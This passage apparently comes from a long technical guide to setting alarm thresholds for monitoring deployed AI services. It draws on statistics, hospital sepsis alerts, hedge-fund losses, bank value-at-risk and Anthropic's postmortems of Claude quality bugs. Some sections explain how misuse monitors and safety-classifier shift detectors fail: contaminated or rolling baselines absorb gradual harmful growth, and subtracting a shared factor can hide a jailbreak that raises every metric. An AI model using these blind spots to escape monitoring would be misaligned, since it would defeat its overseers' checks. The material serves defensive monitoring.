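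The operator can also monitor the spread directly. *Controlling the EWMA $S^2$ control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) examines a chart that detects changes in variance using limits computed from an estimated baseline. Small baselines require wider limits here too, but with fewer than 50 baseline samples of five measurements each, the wider limits may cause the chart to miss a change in variance throughout the planned monitoring period of 1,000 samples. The paper recommends at least 100 baseline samples.

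### Limiting the chance of any false alarm

Control charts limit how often false alarms occur, but a chart with a finite average wait before a false alarm is certain to raise one eventually. *Conformal test martingales*, which the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. They don't assume that the data follow a normal distribution or any other particular shape.

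1. Rank each new value against the baseline. Its p-value is the share of all values, including itself, that are at least as large, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely.
2. Give an imaginary gambler one unit of money to bet on each p-value in advance. A bet on small p-values multiplies the money by 1.5 − p, and a bet on large ones multiplies it by 0.5 + p. If nothing has changed, both factors average 1, so no strategy makes money on average.
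3. Raise an alarm when the money reaches a chosen limit c. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that this ever happens without a change is at most 1/c.

With a limit of 100, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1% however long the monitor runs, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes. But each of the bets above can multiply the money by at most 1.5, so reaching 100 takes at least 12 values. If usage rose tenfold overnight, a monitor of daily totals would need at least 12 days to react, while a three-sigma rule would catch the change on the first day. Bolder bets can shorten the delay, but a baseline of 28 values still can't show how extreme a new record is.

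The 1% guarantee also requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the order of the values carries no information. A weekly cycle breaks this assumption, as does a news story that keeps flags high for several days.

With a calm baseline, the larger problem is that the guarantee applies only to statistically false alarms, meaning those raised when the distribution hasn't changed. When thousands of students arrive and their questions confuse the classifier, the distribution has changed, so the alarm is statistically correct. Reviewers still consider it a false alarm, but the 1% limit doesn't cover it.

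A long quiet period can also make a standard martingale slower to detect a change. The martingale works like a gambler betting that the process has changed, who loses money until it does and then has to win it back. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the detection delay can grow in proportion to the length of the quiet period. They instead start a new gambler at every step and combine the results, so the delay grows only with the logarithm of that length. In one simulation with a mean shift of 1.2 standard deviations, this cut the median delay by a factor of about 350 for the changes that came latest. Their theory assumes independent observations, with one distribution before the change and one after.

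### Allowing for harmless changes in the users

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts the martingales to deployed models whose mix of users changes. The system first monitors the inputs alone. When these shift, it reweights the baseline to match the new mix. If students sent 20% of conversations in the baseline and send 40% now, each baseline conversation from a student counts double, and every other one counts for three quarters. The main monitor raises an alarm only if new results still look unusual against the reweighted baseline.

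One test used data on medical spending and changed the mix of people after 500 new cases. The change was harmless because the model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least as often as intended. A standard martingale still raised alarms, but the weighted one did not. When the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed, the weighted version took an average of 116 to 190 cases to detect it on three datasets, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracks the model's errors directly. The weighted version's delay would be brief for a stream of conversations, but it would last four to six months if each case were a daily total.

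The guarantee assumes that the relationship between inputs and correct answers stays the same and that the weights are accurate. New cases may depend on which values came before, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues call this condition bag sufficiency, and added it after finding that an earlier version of their theorem was wrong without it. The monitor also requires the correct answers. For misuse flags, that means a human judgement on each conversation, which a provider has only for a small and skewed selection.

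Reweighting can't account for kinds of usage that are missing from the baseline. If no students used the model in the first month, there are no student conversations to weight more heavily. WATCH raises an alarm when this happens, which is reasonable, but a reviewer still has to find out whether the new users are doing harm.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried a related form of reweighting on four classifiers that detect harmful text, and it failed silently for three of them. The model that estimated the weights perfectly separated old and new conversations using the classifiers' detailed internal representations, and it gave every old conversation the same minimum weight, which left the baseline unchanged. Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions helped on the one type of shift Leong retested.

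Leong also tested a simpler monitor, which compares the latest 100 or 200 classifier scores with a fixed reference from the start of the stream. It detected 87% of artificial shifts, but most of these were from harmless prompts to mainly harmful ones, which are easier to detect than a small rise in misuse. When traffic was as varied as in real production, false alarms rose 5.4-fold unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on representative traffic.

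### Three ways to keep a baseline

After a regime change, the operator needs new data on what is normal. A *frozen* baseline never changes. A *rolling* baseline covers a fixed recent period, such as the last 28 days. An *exponentially weighted* baseline moves a small fraction λ of the way towards each new value, so older values count less. With λ = 0.07, it lags behind the metric by about 14 days, much like a 28-day rolling average.

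Frozen baselines become outdated. In Khilar's test, for example, thresholds set early fired on far more clean weeks than intended. Rolling and weighted baselines adjust to growth, but they adjust to harmful growth as readily as to harmless growth.

Suppose the daily count of harmful flags rises by one every four days from a baseline of 100, while its standard deviation stays at 10. A fixed upper limit of 130 has a 50% chance of raising an alarm by about day 51. If the limit is instead set 30 above a rolling 28-day mean, the count is on average only 3.6 flags above that mean, however long the growth lasts. After 200 days, the service has 50 extra harmful flags a day, and there is still about a 40% chance that the rolling limit has never raised an alarm.

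A small sudden rise can disappear into a rolling baseline too. If the mean goes from 100 to 110 and stays there, the monitor has less than a one-in-four chance of raising an alarm in the next 28 days. After that, the rolling mean includes the whole rise, and the new level counts as normal. Rolling windows in bank risk models have a similar weakness, which a later section describes.

*Baseline contamination* is harmful activity in the period used to set the thresholds. Khilar found that a gradual rise in such activity during calibration sharply reduced detection by every detector tested, and considers this the most serious threat in the study.

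Khilar proposes keeping a frozen copy of the baseline alongside the rolling one and checking how far the thresholds drift. The rolling baseline can handle daily alerts, while comparison with the frozen copy reveals gradual changes. In the example, the difference between two independent 28-day means has a standard error of 2.7 flags. An operator could order a review whenever the rolling mean is more than three standard errors, or about 8 flags, above the frozen one. With the slow rise of one flag every four days, the rolling mean would reach that gap after about seven weeks.

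The comparison can't show whether the drift is harmful. On a growing service, the gap will often pass 8 flags for harmless reasons, so it makes more sense as a trigger for a scheduled review than as an urgent alarm. The frozen copy also doesn't protect against misuse that was already present when the operator made the copy.

### A hospital alarm when COVID-19 arrived

The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score reaches a set threshold. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted these alerts before and after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case in early 2020. They used the same threshold throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

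| Week relative to the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last week before | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| 1st | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2nd | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 3rd | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 4th | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5th | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 6th | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Daily alerts rose by 43% between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the fourth week after it, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported receiving too many.

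With three-sigma limits, a monitor would have detected this two weeks sooner by tracking the share of patients with an alert than by tracking total alerts. In the eight weeks before the first case, daily alerts averaged 921, with a standard deviation of 42 between weeks. That gives a limit of 1,047, which the daily total first passed in the fourth week. The limit for the share of patients was 10.3%, and the share passed it in the second week. The total took longer to pass its limit because the number of patients was falling.

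Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct, so the rise in alerts doesn't show that the model had become less accurate. Many of them may have identified very ill patients, but the number of alerts could still overload the staff. Wong and colleagues also point out that hospitals had designed their response to the alerts for bacterial sepsis, so it may not suit patients with COVID-19.

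### When to set a new baseline

The calculations and cases above suggest some rules for a provider.

1. **Find the cause first.** Reviewers should read random samples of flagged conversations from before and after the change. If misuse caused the rise, the old baseline should stay as the reference for acceptable use. A Japanese regulator who accepted 52 breach reports a day as normal would no longer get an alarm at the harm itself. An operator can still track further changes from the higher level on a separate chart.
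2. **After a dated change, start again from that date.** If a new classifier caused the shift, the provider can run the old and new versions on the same conversations for a week. If the new version flags twice as many without finding more misuse, the baseline mean doubles to 200, but the operator has to estimate the spread afresh.
3. **Without a date, check that the change lasts.** The operator can reset the CUSUM to zero after an alarm. If the mean has returned to 100, another alarm within four weeks has a chance of only about 4%. If it is still 110, the next alarm takes about ten days on average. A repeat alarm therefore suggests a lasting change, though a long burst can also cause one.
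4. **Treat the new baseline as a small sample.** Four weeks at the new level are no more reliable than the first month was, so the wider limits for small samples apply again.
5. **Keep every earlier baseline.** The record should include the date, the reason, the old and new thresholds and the person who approved the change. Otherwise a series of small, reasonable updates can add up to a large one that nobody chose.
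6. **Don't update the baseline only because reviewers are overloaded.** If the team can't keep up, it can raise the threshold for a fixed period, with an end date and a named person responsible for restoring it.

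## When many measurements drift together

The thresholds described so far each apply to one metric, but a provider may track dozens, such as daily counts of flags for fraud, weapons and self-harm in each region. These metrics often rise and fall together because the same users, classifiers and news stories affect them all. This *correlated drift* makes false alarms arrive in bursts, and a calm baseline shows little sign of it.

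### Fifty thresholds and one shared factor

Suppose a provider monitors 50 metrics and sets each upper threshold so that 1% of normal days exceed it. If the metrics are independent, the chance of no alarms on a normal day is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, so 39% of normal days have at least one false alarm. The average is half an alarm a day, and alarms mostly come one at a time.

The simplest model of metrics that move together has one shared factor:

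X_i = √ρ × F + √(1 − ρ) × e_i

X_i is metric i's distance from its mean, measured in standard deviations. F is the shared factor, such as how busy the service is that day, and e_i is variation that affects only metric i. F and all the e_i are independent standard normal variables. Each X_i then has a variance of ρ + (1 − ρ) = 1, and any two metrics have a correlation of ρ.

Each metric still exceeds its threshold of 2.33 standard deviations on 1% of days, so the average stays at half an alarm a day whatever ρ is. But the alarms now depend on F, because metric i raises one when e_i is larger than (2.33 − √ρ × F)/√(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, this is 3.29 − F.

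| Shared factor F | How often F is at least this high | Chance of an alarm on each metric | Expected alarms among 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | every second day | 0.05% | 0.03 |
| 1 | one day in 6 | 1.1% | 0.6 |
| 2 | one day in 44 | 10% | 5 |
| 3 | one day in 741 | 39% | 19 |

Days with at least one alarm fall from 39% to 17%, so the monitor seems to work better most of the time. But about three days a year have ten or more alarms, which would almost never happen with independent metrics. If a reviewer needs half an hour for each alarm, a day with 19 alarms takes nearly ten hours to review, and a real problem among them may have to wait.

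### Why a calm month hides the connection

An operator could measure the correlations during the baseline period and plan for such days. But correlations measured in a quiet period tend to be too low, even if the relationship between the metrics never changes. Loretan and English (2000), in *Evaluating changes in correlations during periods of high market volatility*, explain this with a theorem about two normally distributed variables, x and y. If their true correlation is ρ, the correlation among observations selected by their value of x is

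ρ / √(ρ² + (1 − ρ²) × σ²/s²)

where σ² is the true variance of x and s² is its variance among the selected observations. When x varies less than usual, it moves y less, while the part of y unrelated to x varies as much as before. The unrelated part therefore makes up more of what the operator sees.

One simulation generated 2.5 million quarters of 60 days each, with a true correlation of 0.5. The median measured correlation was 0.36 in quarters when the variance of x was 30% to 50% of its true value, and 0.61 in quarters when it was 170% to 190%.

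The pattern also fitted real data. Loretan and English compared daily returns on the main German and British stock indexes over 34 quarters, from 1991 to mid-1999. Only a few quarters fell outside the 90% range they would expect if nothing about the two markets had changed. They calculated this range by redrawing individual days at random, which keeps the two markets' returns paired but breaks up runs of turbulent days. A rise in correlations after a launch is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a regime change.

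They warn that if the measurement period is "atypically stable", a risk manager will underestimate both volatility and correlation. Both errors affect the 50 metrics. Suppose the shared factor's standard deviation during the first month is half its later value. In the one-factor model, two metrics with a later correlation of 0.5 then have a correlation of 0.2 in the first month, and each metric's standard deviation is 21% below its later value. A correlation estimated from 28 days of data for a single pair of metrics has a standard error of about 0.18, so the operator can't distinguish 0.2 from zero using that pair alone.

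Thresholds set in that month have an actual false-alarm rate of 3.3% per metric instead of 1%. When the shared factor later rises by three of its normal standard deviations, about 33 alarms go off together instead of 19. Similarly, ordinary accounts in Khilar's chat logs, described earlier, moved together more in later weeks.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

The best-documented case of supposedly separate risks moving together comes from finance. Some hedge funds use computer models to buy certain stocks and bet against others in equal amounts, which cancels out movements of the whole market, the most obvious factor they share. In the week of 6 August 2007, several of these funds suffered record losses at the same time, and the press reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month so far. The major market indexes showed no unusual movements on 7 and 8 August, when the losses began.

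Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day, it bought stocks that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better. It lost 1.2%, 2.8% and 2.9% on three successive days. The three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations, based on the strategy's daily variation in 2006 and assuming independent days. The strategy gained 5.9% on the fourth day. Its loss for the whole week was only 0.43%, so a weekly monitor would have shown nothing unusual.

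"What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?" suggests that at least one large fund had to sell its holdings quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. The sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Some of those funds then sold too, which caused further losses. The shared factor was the similarity of the funds' portfolios, which didn't appear as a risk until someone had to sell.

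The previous crisis, Russia's debt default in August 1998, would not have revealed it. Other types of hedge fund lost heavily then, but the simulated strategy hardly reacted. Khandani and Lo suggest that fewer funds used such strategies at the time, and that those funds borrowed less.

August 1998 also shows how much measured correlations can depend on a single bad month. Khandani and Lo calculated correlations between 13 hedge-fund indexes from April 1994 to December 2000, with and without that month. Leaving out that one month of the 81 lowered the correlation between funds holding distressed companies' debt and one group of multi-strategy funds by 24 percentage points. Bank rules now require some risk estimates to use data from stressed periods, as the next section describes.

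Khandani and Lo's follow-up, also titled *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, found earlier signs of trouble. Portfolios of stocks that looked cheap relative to company accounts had declined steadily through July, while portfolios that followed recent trends had gained. A combined total could have hidden the change. Khandani and Lo stress that their evidence is indirect and their explanation tentative. The comparison with AI monitoring is limited because the funds' reactions to losses caused more losses, whereas an alarm about misuse does not normally cause more misuse.

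### Stricter thresholds for many metrics

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of metrics. To limit false alarms across all 50 metrics to at most 1% of days, the operator allows each metric a rate of 0.02%. In the running example of 100 flags a day, this raises the threshold from 123 to 135. A lasting rise of 20 flags a day in one metric then takes an average of 16 days to detect, up from about three.

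The Bonferroni guarantee holds however the metrics are related, but the correction is stricter than necessary when they are correlated. In the one-factor model with ρ = 0.5, false alarms occur on about 0.7% of days with 50 metrics and 0.4% with 5,000. *FWER Goes to Zero for Correlated Normal* (2021) reports that the family-wise error rate (FWER), the chance of at least one false alarm, approaches zero as the number of metrics grows. This happens because the Bonferroni threshold rises faster than the largest of the metrics' separate fluctuations, so an alarm requires an ever larger move in the shared factor.

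*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* instead recommends limiting the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For each of the 50 metrics, the operator calculates a p-value, here the chance of a value at least that high on a normal day. The operator then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and, for a target of 10%, compares the smallest with 0.2%, the next with 0.4%, and so on up to 10%. The operator finds the last p-value that is below its limit and raises alarms for that metric and all those before it.

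This procedure can make a harmless burst worse. On a day when the shared factor is three standard deviations high, it raises alarms on about 43 of the 50 metrics, compared with 19 for the original thresholds and one for Bonferroni. Its guarantee still holds because the false discovery rate depends on the share of alarms that are false, and when none are real, that share is 100% whether there are 43 alarms or one. According to *The Future of Indirect Evidence* (2010), the procedure tends to work as claimed even under substantial correlation, but estimates of the false discovery rate become less dependable.

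The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee also requires a particular form of positive dependence. Metrics that move in opposite directions, such as refusals and completed tasks, may not meet this requirement. A version that works under any form of dependence divides the target by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/50, or about 4.5 for 50 metrics. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (2020) found that an alternative based on betting-style scores made slightly more discoveries than this version in most simulations.

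Neither correction makes up for a calm baseline. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (2008), which covers tests on thousands of genes, gives an example in which correlation makes the values of unaffected genes spread 10% more widely than theory predicts. As a result, more than twice as many as predicted lie beyond three standard deviations on one side. According to the paper, all such procedures "go wrong if the null distribution is misrepresented", and a monitor's null distribution is its baseline. If the true standard deviation is twice the baseline's, the Bonferroni thresholds for 50 metrics produce about two false alarms a day instead of one every 100 days.

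Repeating the tests every day also makes it hard to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) proves that a monitor with a finite average wait for a false alarm cannot guarantee a rate below 100% at every possible stopping time. For example, if nothing is wrong and an operator stops at the first alarm, every alarm so far is false. The paper proposes dividing the error rate by the expected monitoring time, which allows more errors over a longer period. Operators could instead raise the thresholds over time, but *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains that the monitor may then take very long to detect a late change.

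Some sequential methods can handle any correlation between metrics. *Sequential FDR and pFDR control under arbitrary dependence* (2024), which applies its method to drug-safety databases, even allows all the data streams to be identical.

### Thresholds that take correlation into account

The operator can set one threshold for the highest of the 50 metrics instead of correcting 50 separate thresholds. For each past day, the operator measures every metric in standard deviations from its mean and records the largest value. The threshold is a high quantile of these daily maxima. Like Khilar's thresholds from complete past weeks, this method accounts for correlations between the metrics without estimating them. Using weekly maxima also accounts for persistence from day to day.

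In the one-factor model, this method improves little on Bonferroni unless the metrics are nearly duplicates. To keep false alarms to 1% of days, the threshold is 134 flags when ρ is 0.5 and just under 130 when ρ is 0.9, compared with 135 under Bonferroni. The method also needs a long record. After four weeks there are only four weekly maxima, and the next week has a one-in-five chance of exceeding the highest of them, even if nothing changes. If those weeks were calm, all four maxima are too low. A single metric with heavy tails can also raise the threshold for the other 49.

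A joint distance measure detects unusual combinations. For two metrics that are a and b standard deviations from their means and have a correlation of ρ, the squared *Mahalanobis distance* is

D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²)/(1 − ρ²)

Suppose two metrics have a correlation (ρ) of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above their means, the squared Mahalanobis distance (D²) is 4.2, well below the 1% threshold of 9.2. If one is two standard deviations above its mean and the other is two below, D² is 80. A broken classifier could cause this second pattern if its count falls while related counts rise.

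With more metrics, the operator has to invert the matrix of all their correlations. With 50 metrics and 28 days of records, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the operator must simplify it or use fewer metrics. The distance also increases little when all the metrics rise together. With ρ = 0.5, a rise of two standard deviations in all 50 metrics increases the average D² from 50 to 58, still below the 1% threshold of 76.

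The operator can also estimate the shared factor and subtract it from each metric. *Simultaneous inference* (2008) calls subtraction "an obviously wise first step" in a case where a measuring device had added a periodic disturbance to thousands of gene readings. For a monitor, the simplest estimate is the average of all 50 metrics, each expressed in standard deviations. With ρ = 0.5, subtracting this average removes half of each metric's variance. If one metric rises by two standard deviations, the subtraction increases its daily chance of raising an alarm from 37% to 68%, while the nominal false-alarm rate stays at 1%.

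But this method can hide a harm that affects every metric. Suppose a new jailbreak works for every type of request and raises all 50 metrics by two standard deviations. The average rises by the same amount, so subtracting it cancels the increase, and the monitor raises alarms only at its normal false-alarm rate. The operator should therefore also monitor the average as a separate metric. With a 1% threshold, the average has a 68% chance of raising an alarm on the first day of such an attack.

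Subtracting the average can also create false alarms. If ten of 50 metrics rise by five standard deviations, the average rises by one, and the other 40 appear to fall although they haven't changed. The median would shift less. Removing one shared factor also leaves any others in place, as the hedge funds found.

### Three bugs reported as one problem

Grouping alarms by cause reduces reviewers' work. If 19 counts jump within an hour of a classifier update, the team can investigate them as one incident. Software can group alarms by time, region, model version or recent changes. Language models can help search for the cause, but Palcuie (2026), an Anthropic reliability engineer, argues in the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that they are excellent at reading logs and still confuse correlation with causation.

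Several causes can also look like one. In August and early September 2025, three bugs overlapped in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer prompts.
- On 25 August, a configuration mistake began to cause occasional stray characters, such as Thai or Chinese in an English answer.
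- Another update in the same two days triggered a hidden compiler bug, which sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration.

On 29 August, a routine change in how traffic was spread across servers made the routing error much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users had repeated problems while others saw none. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18%.

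Each bug had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates, so the complaints looked like "random, inconsistent degradation". Complaints spiked on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the spike with the traffic change. Anthropic tracked the reports as a single incident in its log, *Model output quality* (2025), and added an affected model to it as late as 12 September.

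Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a damaged answer could still pass. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the bugs harder to reproduce.

A hypothetical example shows why an overall average would have been slow to react. Suppose users normally complain about 2% of answers, but about 10% when the request was misrouted, and the overall complaint rate has a day-to-day standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. When 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the complaint rate rises to only 2.06%, less than one standard deviation above normal. When 16% are misrouted, it reaches 3.3%, or 13 standard deviations above normal. Tracking a separate rate for each group of servers would reveal the fault in the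 first week. But splitting 50 metrics across five server groups gives 250 metrics, and if each has a 1% chance of a false alarm each day, that means an average of 2.5 false alarms a day.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar confusion in spring 2026. The company had lowered the model's default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning from resumed sessions, and told the model to keep its answers short. These changes affected different users at different times, and internal evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems users reported. A broader set of tests later found that the length instruction had lowered one score by 3%.

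### When several monitors agree

An operator may feel more confident that something is wrong when two monitors raise an alarm on the same day. Suppose each has a 1% false-alarm rate and a 50% chance of detecting real trouble, which occurs on one day in 1,000. After one alarm, the probability of real trouble is about 5%. If the monitors' errors are independent, a second alarm raises it to 71%.

In the one-factor model with ρ = 0.5, when one monitor gives a false alarm, the other also gives one 13% of the time instead of 1%. If the second monitor still has a 50% chance of detecting real trouble, its alarm is much weaker evidence than the first and raises the probability of trouble from 5% to only about 16%.

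Language models used as monitors can have strongly correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For 1,000 sentence pairs, Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

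k/(1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With k = 9 models and an average correlation φ of 0.39, the effective number of independent models is 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6.

The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with the over 99.9% expected if their errors were independent. More sophisticated ways to combine the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. These were language puzzles with disputed answers, so the figures may not apply to misuse monitoring, but monitors built on similar models could share errors in the same way.

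Before relying on agreement between monitors, operators can test whether their errors are independent by running two monitors on the same harmless conversations and counting how many both flag. If each wrongly flags 1%, independent errors would produce about ten joint flags in 100,000 conversations. A count of several hundred would mean that agreement adds much less evidence than it seems to. The test doesn't cover errors that appear only when usage changes, so a different source of information is also useful. In both of Anthropic's incidents, users' reports pointed to problems that the company's own evaluations had missed.

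## Market-risk alarms set in calm markets

Banks estimate thresholds from recent records, and they publish enough about the results to show what happens when a calm period ends. Their usual measure is *value at risk* (VaR), which came into practical use in the early 1990s, according to O'Brien and Szerszen, economists at the US Federal Reserve. VaR is a loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a set probability over a set period. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is $50 million, it should expect to lose more than that on one trading day in 100. Risk managers call a day with a larger loss an *exception*.

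### A threshold that falls in quiet markets

Many banks compute VaR by *historical simulation*. They apply the price changes from each day in a past window, such as the last 250 trading days, to their current holdings and rank the resulting gains and losses. With 250 days, the 99% VaR is roughly the third-largest loss. A few bad days therefore determine the result, and when those days drop out of the window, VaR falls even if the holdings stay the same.

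In *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, Jorion (2009) notes that the daily volatility of the main US stock index averaged only 0.7% from 2004 to 2006. A bank that estimated volatility from 2005 and 2006 would have understated its risk in the next two years. From mid-2007, estimates from a one-year window lagged behind estimates that gave recent days more weight.

Suppose a $1 billion portfolio has normally distributed daily returns with a standard deviation of 0.7% for a year, and the standard deviation then doubles. The correct 99% VaR rises from $16 million to $33 million. The table compares an estimate from a one-year window with an exponentially weighted estimate, which multiplies the weight of each squared return by 0.94 (the value Jorion uses) for every day of its age.

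| Trading days after the change | VaR from a one-year window | VaR from the weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $16 million | $16 million |
| 25 | $19 million | $30 million |
| 125 | $26 million | $33 million |
| 250 | $33 million | $33 million |

With the one-year window, the bank would have about 11 exceptions in the first year instead of 2.5, half of them in the first three months. The weighted estimate adapts faster, but it also drops faster once markets calm down. Twenty-five days later, it is back to $21 million, so a bank that relies on it will enter the next crisis with a low threshold.

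A low VaR can also encourage a bank to take more risk. Nocera (2009) explains in *Risk Mismanagement* that regulators let banks use their own VaR figures to determine how much capital to hold against trading losses, so a low VaR meant a low capital requirement. Jorion notes that many institutions entered 2007 with a lot of borrowed money after the quiet years. Campbell surveyed major banks in *The risk of value-at-risk* and found that their reported VaR rose sharply during 2008, most of all in the last quarter, more than a year after the heavy losses began.

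### The Basel backtest

The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, introduced a test of VaR models in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The current version is in the backtesting chapter of the committee's *Internal models approach*. A bank compares its one-day 99% VaR with its results over the last 250 trading days and counts the exceptions.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier |
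|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

A bank in the amber zone has to hold more capital. In the red zone, the supervisor automatically raises the multiplier and may forbid the model. A day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank can't reduce its count by losing records.

The bank counts exceptions twice, once using its actual results and once using the results it would have had if it had kept the previous evening's positions. The higher count applies. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains that trading during the day can cause losses that the model was never meant to predict, while steady fee income can hide a faulty model.

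The same guidance calculates how often models of different quality would reach each zone, assuming independent days.

| True share of days with an exception | Chance of 5 or more in 250 days | Chance of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 56.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 87.2% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 99.5% | 80.5% |

If supervisors used a single cutoff of five exceptions, they would reject one accurate model in nine every year, but raising it to ten would make them accept most models that produce exceptions three times too often. The Committee therefore decided against a single cutoff. In the amber zone between five and ten, supervisors should ask the bank for more information before they act.

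The zones penalise a bank only for having too many exceptions. A bank that has had none for years stays in the green zone.

### Exceptions in 2007 and 2008

The figures below come mainly from Jorion and from *VaR Exceedances at Large Financial Institutions* (2015), which the risk-software company Northstar compiled from US regulatory filings. UBS published its 2008 figure in its annual report.

| Bank | VaR level | Expected per year | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
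|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 99% | 2.5 | 0 | 29 | 50 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 2.5 | 2 | 9 | 25 |
| Bank of America | 99% | 2.5 | 0 | 14 | 2 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 99% | 2.5 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 12.5 | 0 | 27 | – |
| Morgan Stanley | 95% | 12.5 | 1 | 15 | 18 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 12.5 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 12.5 | 1 | 4 | – |

The exceptions clustered in the second half of 2007. Jorion gives quarterly figures for five of these banks, and only four of their exceptions fell in the first half. According to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, a trade-press report, Merrill Lynch admitted that VaR had "significantly underestimated actual losses". Credit Suisse announced it would build higher correlations between assets into its models.

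Before the crisis, the UBS model had overstated risk. Its 16 exceptions in the third quarter of 2007 were its first since 1998, according to the same report. A record with no exceptions falls in the green zone, but an accurate 99% model would have produced about 20 from 1999 to 2006, and the chance of it producing none was about one in 500 million.

Other banks had similar records. Northstar counted 12 exceptions at seven firms in the years before the crisis, when accurate models would have produced 141. After the crisis, from 2009 to 2014, it counted 30 at six firms, compared with about 264 expected.

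Long data windows can explain part of this pattern. UBS used five years of data and acknowledged in its 2008 annual report that this made VaR slow to respond to higher volatility. During a long calm, such a window still contains older, more volatile days, so VaR is too high for current conditions but may be far too low for a crisis. Northstar doubts that slow models explain all of the pattern. Banks may also overstate VaR slightly to avoid the higher multiplier, though that can't explain the excess exceptions during the crisis.

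Lehman Brothers had only four exceptions in 2007, a third of the expected number, and went bankrupt in September 2008. As Northstar points out, a firm that doubles all its positions doubles both its VaR and its losses, so its number of exceptions stays the same. The count can show whether the threshold fits the portfolio, but not whether the firm can afford the risk.

Goldman Sachs came close to the expected number in both years, and it had also reacted early to a weaker signal. Nocera reports that its mortgage business lost money on ten days in a row in December 2006. The losses were small, but about 15 people met for three hours to review the firm's positions and decided to reduce its exposure to mortgages. According to Nocera, VaR and the firm's other risk models had also begun to suggest that something was wrong. Jorion writes that losses exceeded VaR for several days in a row, but Nocera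 does not report this. If losing days are as common as winning ones, the chance that ten particular days in a row are all losses is about one in 1,000. If each loss stayed below VaR, a rule applied to each day separately would have missed this run, while a cumulative-sum chart might have caught it.

Volatility jumped again in March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic reached Western markets, and many banks had more exceptions than their models predicted. That June, the European Union allowed supervisors to exclude exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from a fault in the model. This avoided raising capital requirements during the crisis. But the distinction is hard to apply, because a window with too few bad days can itself be a fault in the model.

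### Twenty-five standard deviations

In August 2007, a Goldman Sachs hedge fund was down 27% for the year. David Viniar, Goldman's chief financial officer, told the *Financial Times* that the firm had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Some commentators took this to mean a once-in-100,000-years event.

Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* that, if daily losses are normally distributed, the chance of a loss at least 25 standard deviations from the mean is about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸. With 250 trading days a year, the average wait for one such day is 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. Under the same assumption, a loss that happens once in 100,000 years is only about 5.4 standard deviations from the mean.

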